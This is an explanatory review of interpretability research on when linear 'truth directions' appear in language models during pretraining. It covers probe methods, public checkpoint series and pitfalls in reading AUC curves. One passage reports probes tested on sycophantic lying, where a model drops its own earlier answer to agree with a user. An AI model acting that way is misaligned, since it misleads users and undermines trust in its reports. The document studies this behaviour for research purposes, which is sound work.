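# When Language Models Come to Separate True from False During Pretraining

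## What is a truth representation, and what do training checkpoints let us see?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, start out random. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers gradually adjust the weights using billions or trillions of words of web pages, books and code, until the predictions become good. Researchers have repeatedly found that when a finished model processes a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the numbers it computes internally differ systematically from those it computes for a false one, and a very simple classifier can detect the difference. They call this pattern, which nobody set out to create, a truth representation.

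Most of this work studies models after training has ended, so it doesn't show when in pretraining the pattern arises, or whether it arises suddenly or gradually. Answering those questions requires models whose developers saved copies during training and published them.

### From text to activations

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the start of a passage, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. During pretraining, software compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable. A training step is one such update, computed on a large batch of passages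 at once.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The vectors at each layer and token are the model's activations. Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so in "New Orleans" the vector at "New" contains no information from "Orleans", while the vector at the last token of a sentence can contain information from the whole sentence.

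Researchers therefore usually look for a representation of truth at the end of a statement. They write a list of statements labelled true or false, run each through the model, and save one layer's activation at the final token, which is often the full stop. They fit a linear probe on some of these activations and test it on statements they held back. The probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The activation is its only input, and the language model doesn't change during the process.

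There are two common ways to choose the probe's weights. One is logistic regression, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, set out in its plainest form. They subtract the average activation from each activation to get h, and then fit a vector w so that

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes as close as possible to the labels. The vector w is the truth direction at that layer. The other way needs no fitting: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract. The result, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, points from the centre of the false group to the centre of the true group.

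Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the choice between logistic regression and the difference of means matters. If the activations also encode another property of the sentence, along a direction not at right angles to truth, logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference. This helps classification, but w no longer points along the direction in which truth varies. The difference of means avoids this tilt as long as the other property is equally common among true and false statements.

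### A worked example

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Three true training statements give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three false ones give (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3). The true group has mean (4, 2) and the false group has mean (1, 3). The difference of means is (3, −1), so a new activation (a, b) gets the score 3a − b. The results for six held-out statements are as follows.

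| Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| true | (4, 1) | 11 |
| true | (3, 2) | 7 |
| true | (2, 2) | 4 |
| false | (3, 3) | 6 |
| false | (1, 1) | 2 |
| false | (0, 2) | −2 |

The probe needs a cut-off score to label statements true or false. The midpoint between the two training means is (2.5, 2.5), which scores 5. With 5 as the cut-off, the probe labels four of the six statements correctly. It mislabels the true statement that scores 4 and the false one that scores 6.

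Most of this literature reports the AUC, which is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. It needs no cut-off. Here there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The true statements at 11 and 7 each score above all three false ones, and the one at 4 scores above two, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the AUC unchanged, though it could sharply lower accuracy at a fixed cut-off. The AUC is therefore convenient for comparing checkpoints, since the typical size of activations may drift during training.

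An AUC far below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the probe usually ranks false statements above true ones. For example, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" inserted. At layers 4 to 10, the AUC was close to 0.

### What "true" covers

"Truth" has a narrow meaning in these experiments. Marks and Tegmark use it for the factuality of short declarative sentences whose truth or falsehood hardly anyone would dispute. Their sentences place cities in countries, translate Spanish words, or compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other sets contain negated versions of these sentences or join two of them with "and" or "or". They exclude correct answers to questions, deception such as dishonest expressions of opinion, and obedience to an instruction such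 as "Answer this question incorrectly".

Much of the work went into removing shortcuts that a probe could use instead of truth. Each city has one true and one false sentence, and the false countries were drawn with the same frequency as they had among the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. Probability is a harder shortcut to remove, because true sentences are often also probable. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B (a model from Meta) assigned to the text was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. Negation reverses the correlation, to −0.63 for city statements and −0.89 for translations, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. A probe that does well on both plain and negated sentences therefore cannot be measuring probability alone.

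Marks and Tegmark concede that simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) builds this overlap into its definition by treating truth as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. That is probably the more honest definition for a question about pretraining, because the model has only text to learn from.

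### What probes found in finished models

Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, though the two kinds of sentence look almost nothing alike. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements are often false.

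The activations encoded different features depending on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated into true and false, but along opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

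In their last test, they intervened on the model while it ran. They gave it a few labelled examples and a new statement, asked for TRUE or FALSE, and added the truth direction to the activations of false statements. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion model, the direction computed as a difference of means from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85, and 0.97 for the reverse change from true to false. The direction from logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although its probes classified about as well. So two probes with nearly equal accuracy can find directions that affect the output very differently.

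In this literature, the "emergence" of truth usually means that a truth representation appears in larger models or at deeper layers, which is different from appearing later in training.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind of truth transferred well to the other four, but did barely better than chance (AUC around 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where a model drops its own earlier answer to agree with a user. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the same activations contain some truth directions that work in nearly every domain and others that work in only one. A probe's failure to transfer from one dataset to another is therefore only weak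 evidence that no general direction exists.

They also compared models before and after post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. Pretraining checkpoints all come before post-training, so results from chat models may not apply to them.

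Probe results also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found near-perfect probes for simple facts in early layers, but for arithmetic only in much later ones. The backwards probes described above were no longer backwards in the middle layers. This suggests that early layers encode something tied to sentence polarity (whether the sentence contains "not") and that a more general truth direction takes over in later layers. A study that follows a single layer through training has to account for these differences.

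Even for simple facts, one direction may not capture all the truth-related information in a model's activations. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a full linear probe with a single axis obtained without training, and reports that the gap between them widens with the share of facts the model cannot produce. That share is large early in pretraining, so if the same relation holds across checkpoints, a single-axis measure would understate how much of this information early checkpoints contain.

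### Why a good probe does not show belief

A high AUC shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about truth, but not that the model uses that information. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate; it should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true; it should be uniform, working the same way across subjects; and the model should use it in producing output. An ordinary probe test mainly measures accuracy. Transfer tests provide some evidence about uniformity, and only interventions test use.

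The evidence is mixed on whether models use truth representations when they produce answers. The LLaMA-2 interventions changed the model's answers as predicted. But when Ying and colleagues steered models along the most general truth direction, performance got slightly worse, while steering along domain-specific directions raised confidence in correct answers. The direction that best fits the phrase "representation of truth in general" may therefore do little to make outputs truthful.

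Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simple features of the input text could predict the same label. This matters even more for a curve of scores over training, for reasons given in a later section.

None of this makes belief impossible. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system trained only to predict the next token could still have beliefs, since tracking the truth could be a good way to predict text. They say that sceptics who deny this confuse a system's goal with the means by which it reaches that goal. Whether and when models come to track the truth is an empirical question that training checkpoints can help answer.

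### The public checkpoint series

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. A researcher can run the same statements through a series of checkpoints, fit a probe to each, and plot the probes' AUC against the amount of training text processed. Most companies publish only the final weights. A few groups have released the whole series along with the training data, so researchers can also check what text the model had been trained on by a given point.

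The most convenient series for early training is still Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English documents, in the same order. A second set of eight models uses a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the full run of 143,000 steps covers 299.9 billion tokens, as the paper reports. Every 1,000 steps is about 2.1 billion tokens.

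| Pythia step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 134 million |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion |

Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one after every 1,000 steps. Two details can cause errors in studies that match checkpoints to data. The deduplicated dataset has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it begin a second pass at roughly step 98,700. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order.

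Pythia is small by present standards. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) were trained for much longer. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) trained the first version, with a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.46 trillion, at about 4 million tokens per step. They also published the data and the means to reconstruct each batch. A revised 7-billion-parameter model followed. According to *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), the revised model has checkpoints every 500 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, up to step 161,000, and every 1,000 steps from there to the end at step 651,581.

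OLMo 2 is larger still. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports training totals of 4.05 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, 5.6 trillion for the 13-billion and 6.6 trillion for the 32-billion. There is also a 1-billion model. Ai2's *OLMo* code repository lists checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, but the number of tokens per step varies with model size. Dividing the published token counts by the step counts gives about 2.1 million tokens per step for the 1-billion model, 4.2 million for the 7-billion and 8.4 million for the 13-billion. By step 10,000, these models have therefore seen about 21, 42 and 84 billion tokens respectively, so comparisons between models should use tokens rather than steps.

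After the main OLMo 2 run, Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model three separate times on 50 billion tokens of selected high-quality text, in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. The published final model is therefore not a checkpoint from any single run.

Ai2's supplementary release, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps of the 1-billion-parameter model. These checkpoints come from a rerun that began with the same initial weights but did not reproduce the original run exactly. In that range, the two releases share only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which suggests that the original has far fewer early checkpoints than the general description implies.

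The newest generation, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The team released all intermediate checkpoints and the data mix for every stage.

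Amber, from the LLM360 project, has the most regular design. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens of public text, divided them into 360 equal chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens, and released a checkpoint of one 6.7-billion-parameter model after each chunk. The shuffle gave every chunk nearly the same mixture of sources, so a change between two checkpoints is unlikely to come from a change in the kind of text. Liu and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on every checkpoint. Scores for commonsense completion and school science rose steadily, while the score on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, appeared to fall. That result concerns the model's answers and not its activations, but it is a reason not to assume that all measures related to truth improve together.

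| Series | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per step | Checkpoint spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.1 million | steps 1 to 512 by doubling, then every 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo, first version | 1 and 7 billion | 2 and 2.46 trillion | 4.2 million | about 4.2 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | 4 to 6.6 trillion | 2.1 to 8.4 million | nominally 1,000 steps or fewer |
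| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | — | all saved checkpoints, by stage |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 4.6 million | 3.5 billion tokens |

The spacing of checkpoints limits which changes a study can detect. Amber's first trained checkpoint comes after the first billion tokens, so it can't show when earlier changes happened. Researchers often use even fewer checkpoints so that they can compare model families. For example, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Amber roughly every 20 billion tokens, although Pythia alone has 20 checkpoints before the 20-billion-token mark.

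## When does the truth representation appear, and does it appear suddenly?

In the one large model that researchers have probed for truth from its first training steps, the probe begins to distinguish true from false text between about 2 and 10 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run. Its AUC climbs quickly until about 40 billion tokens and slowly after that. Probes on four other models also suggest an early rise. The checkpoints in all these studies are too far apart to show whether the representation first appears suddenly, and the smooth climb that follows could consist of many small jumps.

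### Pythia-6.9B from start to finish

Ravfogel and colleagues tested 15 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Their statements came from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual assertions such as which language a person speaks. Each input has four statements in a row, and the ones before the last are either all true or all false. At the last statement they took three measurements:

- Factual recall is the share of cases in which the model's most probable next token is the correct one.
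- The entropy gap compares the model's uncertainty after a false context with its uncertainty after a true one. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely.
- The probe AUC comes from a linear probe trained to tell, from the activations, whether the context was true or false.

| Step | Tokens seen | Factual recall | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
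|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 41.9 billion | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 125.8 billion | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 251.7 billion | 84.2% | 0.536 | 0.835 |
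| 130,000 | 272.6 billion | 85.8% | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

At step 1,000 the probe can't separate true from false statements. At step 3,000 its AUC is above 0.5 for the first time, and the entropy gap has grown from almost zero to about two fifths of its final value. The entropy gap doesn't depend on a probe, so its growth shows that the model's own predictions have started to differ after true and false contexts. By step 20,000, with 14% of training done, the AUC has made 79% of its total rise from step 1,000 to the end.

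The measure is noisy. In the first row, at step 0, the weights are random, so the AUC should be about 0.5, but it is 0.383. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the pretrained model. Chance alone could explain Pythia's low value if the test set was small. With 50 true and 50 false items, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.06, which would put 0.383 two standard deviations below 0.5. The way the items were split between training and test sets could also be responsible.

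The error at step 0 is as large as the whole rise from step 1,000 to step 3,000, so the AUC of 0.587 at step 3,000 is weak evidence by itself. It becomes convincing because every later value is higher and the entropy gap and factual recall changed in the same interval. Still, it is safer to place the onset between steps 1,000 and 5,000 than by step 3,000. The AUC also fluctuates late in the run, dropping from 0.835 to 0.783 and returning to 0.831 within 23,000 steps. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the entropy gap keeps widening after step 80,000, but the AUC gains only 0.03 after that point, which is too little to interpret given these fluctuations.

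Another limit is that the probe predicts whether the surrounding context is true, whereas most work on finished models tests single statements. Several false statements in a row give more evidence than one, so the probe might succeed earlier in training. But it might succeed later if the model's ability to carry that evidence forward to the last statement develops after its ability to register one falsehood. False contexts are also less probable text, so part of the early signal could be a response to surprising wording.

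The results also come from one training run of one model. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the modest final scores partly to Pythia having too little training for its size, so a model trained for longer might follow a different curve. Repeating the test on other runs of small models would take little compute. Saphra, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) released PolyPythias, a set of 45 extra Pythia runs, with nine new random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A brief search turned up no truth probes on these runs, on other sizes of the original Pythia or on OLMo 2 checkpoints, though some may exist.

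### Amber and the first OLMo

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed far more checkpoints, using all 360 of Amber's. They joined each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions to a correct or incorrect candidate answer. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each of the 32 layers at every checkpoint, for a total of 11,520 probes.

At each layer, accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated for the rest of training. It was highest in the middle layers, around 12 to 18. Qian and colleagues present the accuracies only as plots, so the size of the rise can't be compared with Pythia's. They conclude that the model can already separate true from false answers early in pretraining, and that further training doesn't appear to improve the separation much. They repeated the test on the first 60 checkpoints of the original OLMo-7B and found the same pattern.

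Each label here applies to one question and answer, so the probe is closer to a truth probe in the usual sense than one trained on Pythia's context label. However, TruthfulQA is a small and unusual dataset. Qian and colleagues set half of it aside for other tests, which left each probe about 40% of the data for training and 10% for evaluation. Some of the later fluctuation could come from such small samples, so a dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the truth representation.

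Amber's developers found that its TruthfulQA score appeared to fall during training, while probe accuracy stayed at or near its early level. The activations can evidently contain information about which answers are true without making the model choose those answers. Qian and colleagues also used directions from a halfway checkpoint to steer a finished chat model, and a later section covers the results.

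A bigger difficulty is that other properties showed the same pattern as truth. Qian and colleagues ran the same procedure on four of them: whether a text is toxic, violates someone's privacy, expresses a stereotype, or has random changes in letter case. All four showed the early rise followed by fluctuation. Detecting random changes in letter case has almost nothing to do with truth, so the shared timing suggests that the rise partly reflects a general improvement in how the model represents text.

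*harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post about another concept, reaches a similar conclusion. It follows directions for several subcategories of harmful text through OLMo's training and finds that they change closely in sync, growing early, then shrinking and settling. The post attributes this more to shifts in the whole representation than to learning about each kind of harm. If the same is true of truth, an early rise in AUC might mark when the model starts to represent sentences well in general. Testing this would require comparing truth with several unrelated concepts at closely spaced checkpoints.

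### Fitting and compression

Qian and colleagues also looked at the Amber checkpoints through mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another. For two continuous variables it is

I(X; Y) = ∫∫ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx dy,

which is zero when the variables are independent. They let X be the activations at the first layer, as a stand-in for the input text, T the activations at a later layer, and Y the true or false labels. They then followed I(T; X) and I(T; Y) through training.

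Mutual information is very hard to compute for vectors with thousands of numbers, so they used a substitute called HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. It asks whether pairs of sentences that are similar in one set of variables are also similar in the other:

HSIC = tr(K_X H K_T H) / (n − 1)².

Here n is the number of sentences. The matrix K_X holds the similarity of every pair of sentences in X, K_T does the same for T, and H subtracts the averages. The similarity of two activations x and x′ is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar.

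For TruthfulQA, I(T; X) rose and then fell, while I(T; Y) rose throughout. Qian and colleagues call the short first phase "fitting", because the model learns to preserve information about both the input and the label. They call the much longer second phase "compression", because the model discards details of the input and keeps what is relevant to the label. Earlier research had described the same two phases in conventional neural networks.

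This result depended on the spacing of the checkpoints. In the released Amber series, I(T; X) only fell. Qian and colleagues suspected that they were missing something before the first checkpoint, so they retrained the model from random weights on the first chunk of data and saved it more often. The new checkpoints showed the initial rise. The whole fitting phase had taken place within about the first 3.5 billion tokens, too early for the public checkpoints to show it.

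The compression interpretation needs more caution. HSIC depends on distances between activations, so if activations grow during training and σ doesn't grow with them, the estimate can change even when no information is gained or lost. The first-layer activations also change as the model trains, so a fall in I(T; X) doesn't necessarily mean that the later layer discards more of the original text.

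The steady rise in I(T; Y) still contrasts with probe accuracies, which stopped improving early. A linear probe can pick out a small difference between true and false statements and ignore everything else. HSIC uses all the distances, so it increases as that difference makes up more of the overall variation. Truth could therefore keep becoming more prominent in the activations long after probe accuracy has levelled off.

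The number of phases depends on the measurement. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed how widely activations spread across directions in Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints, without reference to truth, and found three phases at every depth of the network. These phases differ from the ones Ravfogel and colleagues describe, in which a model first memorises facts and then learns to separate true from false.

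### Olmo 3

The most precise truth measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which uses a dataset built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false partner replaces the answer with "United States Marine Corps". Every wrong answer is true of someone else. The statements cover 37 kinds of fact, and probes could train on up to a million labelled examples.

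Wu and Wei's main experiments use finished models, but an appendix follows Olmo 3 during pretraining. They used a linear probe at the last token and reported its error as 1 minus the AUC. The table shows their results converted back to AUC, for probes trained on a million labels.

| Point in training | 7-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint tested | 0.714 (step 10,000) | 0.823 (step 15,000) |
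| End of main pretraining | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| End of second stage | 0.895 | — |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |

The test set has 36,000 examples, so the AUC of a probe that guessed at random would vary by only about 0.003. The differences between checkpoints are far too large to come from sampling noise in the test set. Each label also applies to a single statement, which removes the ambiguity in the Pythia experiment.

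Comparing the timing with Pythia's requires converting steps to tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) gives 1,413,814 as the last step of the 7-billion-parameter model's first stage. If that stage used the full 5.9 trillion tokens, each step processed about 4.2 million, and the model reached step 10,000 after roughly 42 billion. By then, only 0.7% into the stage, its AUC had already risen 55% of the way from 0.5 to its value in the released model. The 32-billion-parameter model's AUC had risen 75% of the way by step 15,000. So a large part of the rise happened before Wu and Wei's first measurement, and their data can't show when it began.

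Their results do show that improvement can continue for trillions of tokens, which wasn't clear from Amber, and that it can speed up again. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error fell by 30%, from 0.151 to 0.105, during the second stage, which used about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as the first. The switch to a different mixture of text at that stage probably matters more than the number of tokens.

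The number of labels can also affect the estimated onset. On finished models from another family, Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei estimated how many labelled examples a last-token probe needs to get halfway from chance to its best possible error. The probe needed about 1,800 examples on the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 15 on the largest, which has 72 billion. If early checkpoints resemble small models in this respect, a probe trained on a few hundred labels could miss a signal that a million labels would reveal, and so date the onset too late.

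### How the time axis and the score change the shape

Whether a rise looks sudden depends on the scale used for training steps. In the Pythia table, the AUC gains 0.287 between steps 1,000 and 20,000, and 0.077 between step 20,000 and the end. The early rate per thousand steps is 24 times the later one, so a plot with evenly spaced steps shows a steep rise followed by a long plateau. A logarithmic axis gives each doubling of training the same width. The AUC gains 0.066 per doubling before step 20,000 and 0.027 after it, a ratio of about 2.5, so on this axis the same data look like a gradual rise that slows somewhat.

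Both plots are valid. The linear one shows the effect of a given amount of additional training at each point. The logarithmic one shows additional training relative to the training already done, and it makes the earliest steps visible. A claim that truth emerges "suddenly" needs a timescale for comparison, because Pythia's onset took a few thousand steps, which is short compared with the whole run but long compared with a single update.

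The choice of score also affects how sudden the change looks. Suppose probe scores for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres grows by one standard deviation in each period of training. The AUC would rise from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and then just under 1.00. Although the separation grows steadily, the AUC makes about half of its possible gain in the first period and almost none in the last, because it can't exceed 1.

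For this reason, Wu and Wei plot the error on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal percentage reductions. The error of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model falls by 43% by step 10,000, from 0.5 (chance) to 0.286. It then falls by 47%, to 0.151, by the end of the first stage. On this scale, the early period no longer accounts for most of the improvement, although it is still remarkably short.

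Scores with a threshold can have the opposite problem, showing a sudden jump when the underlying change is steady. Suppose the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" rises over four checkpoints from 20% to 25%, 30% and 35%, while the strongest wrong answer stays at 33%. A measure that counts only the most probable token would mark the first three checkpoints wrong and the fourth right. The recall column in the Pythia table uses this kind of measure. The AUC has no cut-off, so the problem doesn't affect it directly, but it does affect accuracies such as those for Amber.

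The checkpoints are also too widely spaced to show whether the onset is abrupt. Ravfogel and colleagues have no measurement between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so a line drawn between those two points would hide a jump at any step in between. Pythia offers only one more checkpoint there, at step 2,000. The early-training release of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model would trace the first 76 billion tokens well, but it has no more than two or three checkpoints inside the interval where Pythia's signal first appeared. Settling the question would require training through the interval again and saving the model much more often, as Qian and colleagues did for Amber.

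### Many sudden changes can make a smooth curve

Even a perfectly smooth AUC curve wouldn't prove that learning is gradual, because each value averages over many facts. Suppose a test contains 800 facts, each with one true and one false statement, and the model learns each fact in a single step. The probe scores both statements 0 before that step, and afterward it scores the true one +1 and the false one −1.

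Let f be the share of facts learned so far. A random true statement scores above a random false one unless the model has learned neither of the facts involved. That happens with probability (1 − f)², and the result is then a tie, which counts as half. So

AUC = 1 − (1 − f)² / 2.

Suppose the model knows none of the facts at step 500 and learns 100 of them each time the number of training steps doubles, perhaps because some facts are more common in the training text than others.

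| Step | Facts learned | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.617 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.719 |
| 4,000 | 300 | 0.805 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 0.875 |
| 16,000 | 500 | 0.930 |
| 32,000 | 600 | 0.969 |
| 64,000 | 700 | 0.992 |
| 128,000 | 800 | 1.000 |

Each fact goes from useless to perfect in one step, but no single fact moves the overall AUC by more than 0.00125, so the curve looks smooth.

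A different history could produce nearly the same data. Suppose the model learns to recall the facts on the schedule above, but has no general way to mark statements as true or false until step 4,000, when a shared mechanism appears and immediately works for all 300 facts the model knows. The AUC would stay at 0.5 until step 4,000, jump to 0.805, and follow the table from there. A researcher whose first checkpoint is at step 8,000 would get exactly the same numbers in both cases. Olmo 3's earliest measurement, at step 10,000, leaves this kind of uncertainty.

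The separation appears abruptly in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers but more gradually in Pythia. They suggest a similar explanation for this difference, that training on web text keeps introducing new facts. That is plausible, but their table can't be used to test it because it combines all the facts at each checkpoint.

Following individual facts through training could help show whether the model learns to separate true from false one fact at a time or through a shared mechanism that switches on. In the first case, the scores of true and false statements should move apart at different times for different facts. In the second, they should move apart at the same time for all the facts the model could already recall. Grouping facts by how often they occur in the published training data would make the difference easier to see.

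### Can the ability disappear again?

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that a model doesn't always keep an ability once it has acquired it, though most discussion of emergence assumes it does. They tested verification by asking the model whether statements were true, not by probing its activations. Their prompts began with obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each correctly labeled. The test claims were either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, or common misconceptions. A model that judges claims by whether they sound true will do well on the examples and badly on the test.

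Performance on this test jumped up and down between Olmo 3 checkpoints throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues found the same fluctuations in other tasks where a tempting pattern competes with the correct answer. The most extreme example is an arithmetic task, on which the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Performance on ten ordinary datasets was stable.

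Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the jumps. The jumps remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers, so a scoring threshold alone wasn't creating them. One further training step barely changed the model's answers, even with a high learning rate, so the states are stable over short periods. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings on a related task but didn't remove them. They suspect that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determine which one dominates.

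These reversals may not reflect changes in the truth representation, since the model could still encode whether a claim is true while its answer follows how plausible the claim sounds. But the reversals happen between checkpoints only 20 billion tokens apart, and Wu and Wei probed just five checkpoints from the 32-billion-parameter model's main pretraining run. A steady improvement across those five is compatible with large reversals in between. Running truth probes on the checkpoints where verification collapsed would show whether the representation collapsed too.

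## What can make a probe curve over checkpoints misleading?

A probe's score can rise early in training, level off or fluctuate for reasons unrelated to truth. The wording of the statements may reveal the labels, the score may reach its maximum while the activations keep changing, the choice of layer or probe may shape the curve, or the test may be too small. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from probes for moral or harmful content, since few researchers have run the same checks on truth. The same sources of error apply to truth probes because the method is the same, though the exact training steps and scores don't carry over.

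### Word cues that work even in an untrained model

Before training, a model's weights are random, so it can't represent what is true or harmful. But its activations still depend on the words in the input, because each token has its own random vector and the random layers mix these vectors without erasing them. If one class of sentences tends to use different words from the other, a probe can separate the classes by those words alone.

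In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Daniele Pace, Bryan Maruyama and Lorenzo Pacchiardi found an extreme case of this. They studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, starting from random initialisation. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, they used the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts as a probe. The harmful prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes already had an AUC of around 0.9 in the untrained model.

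They then removed possible cues from the test prompts. When a language model rewrote the prompts in different vocabulary, the early AUC for some kinds of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even at random initialisation. Next they used test sets from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". On these matched prompts the untrained model scored close to chance, and the AUC rose with training. When the harmless prompts also had a different sentence structure, the early scores were high again. A probe can therefore predict the labels from sentence structure as well as from vocabulary.

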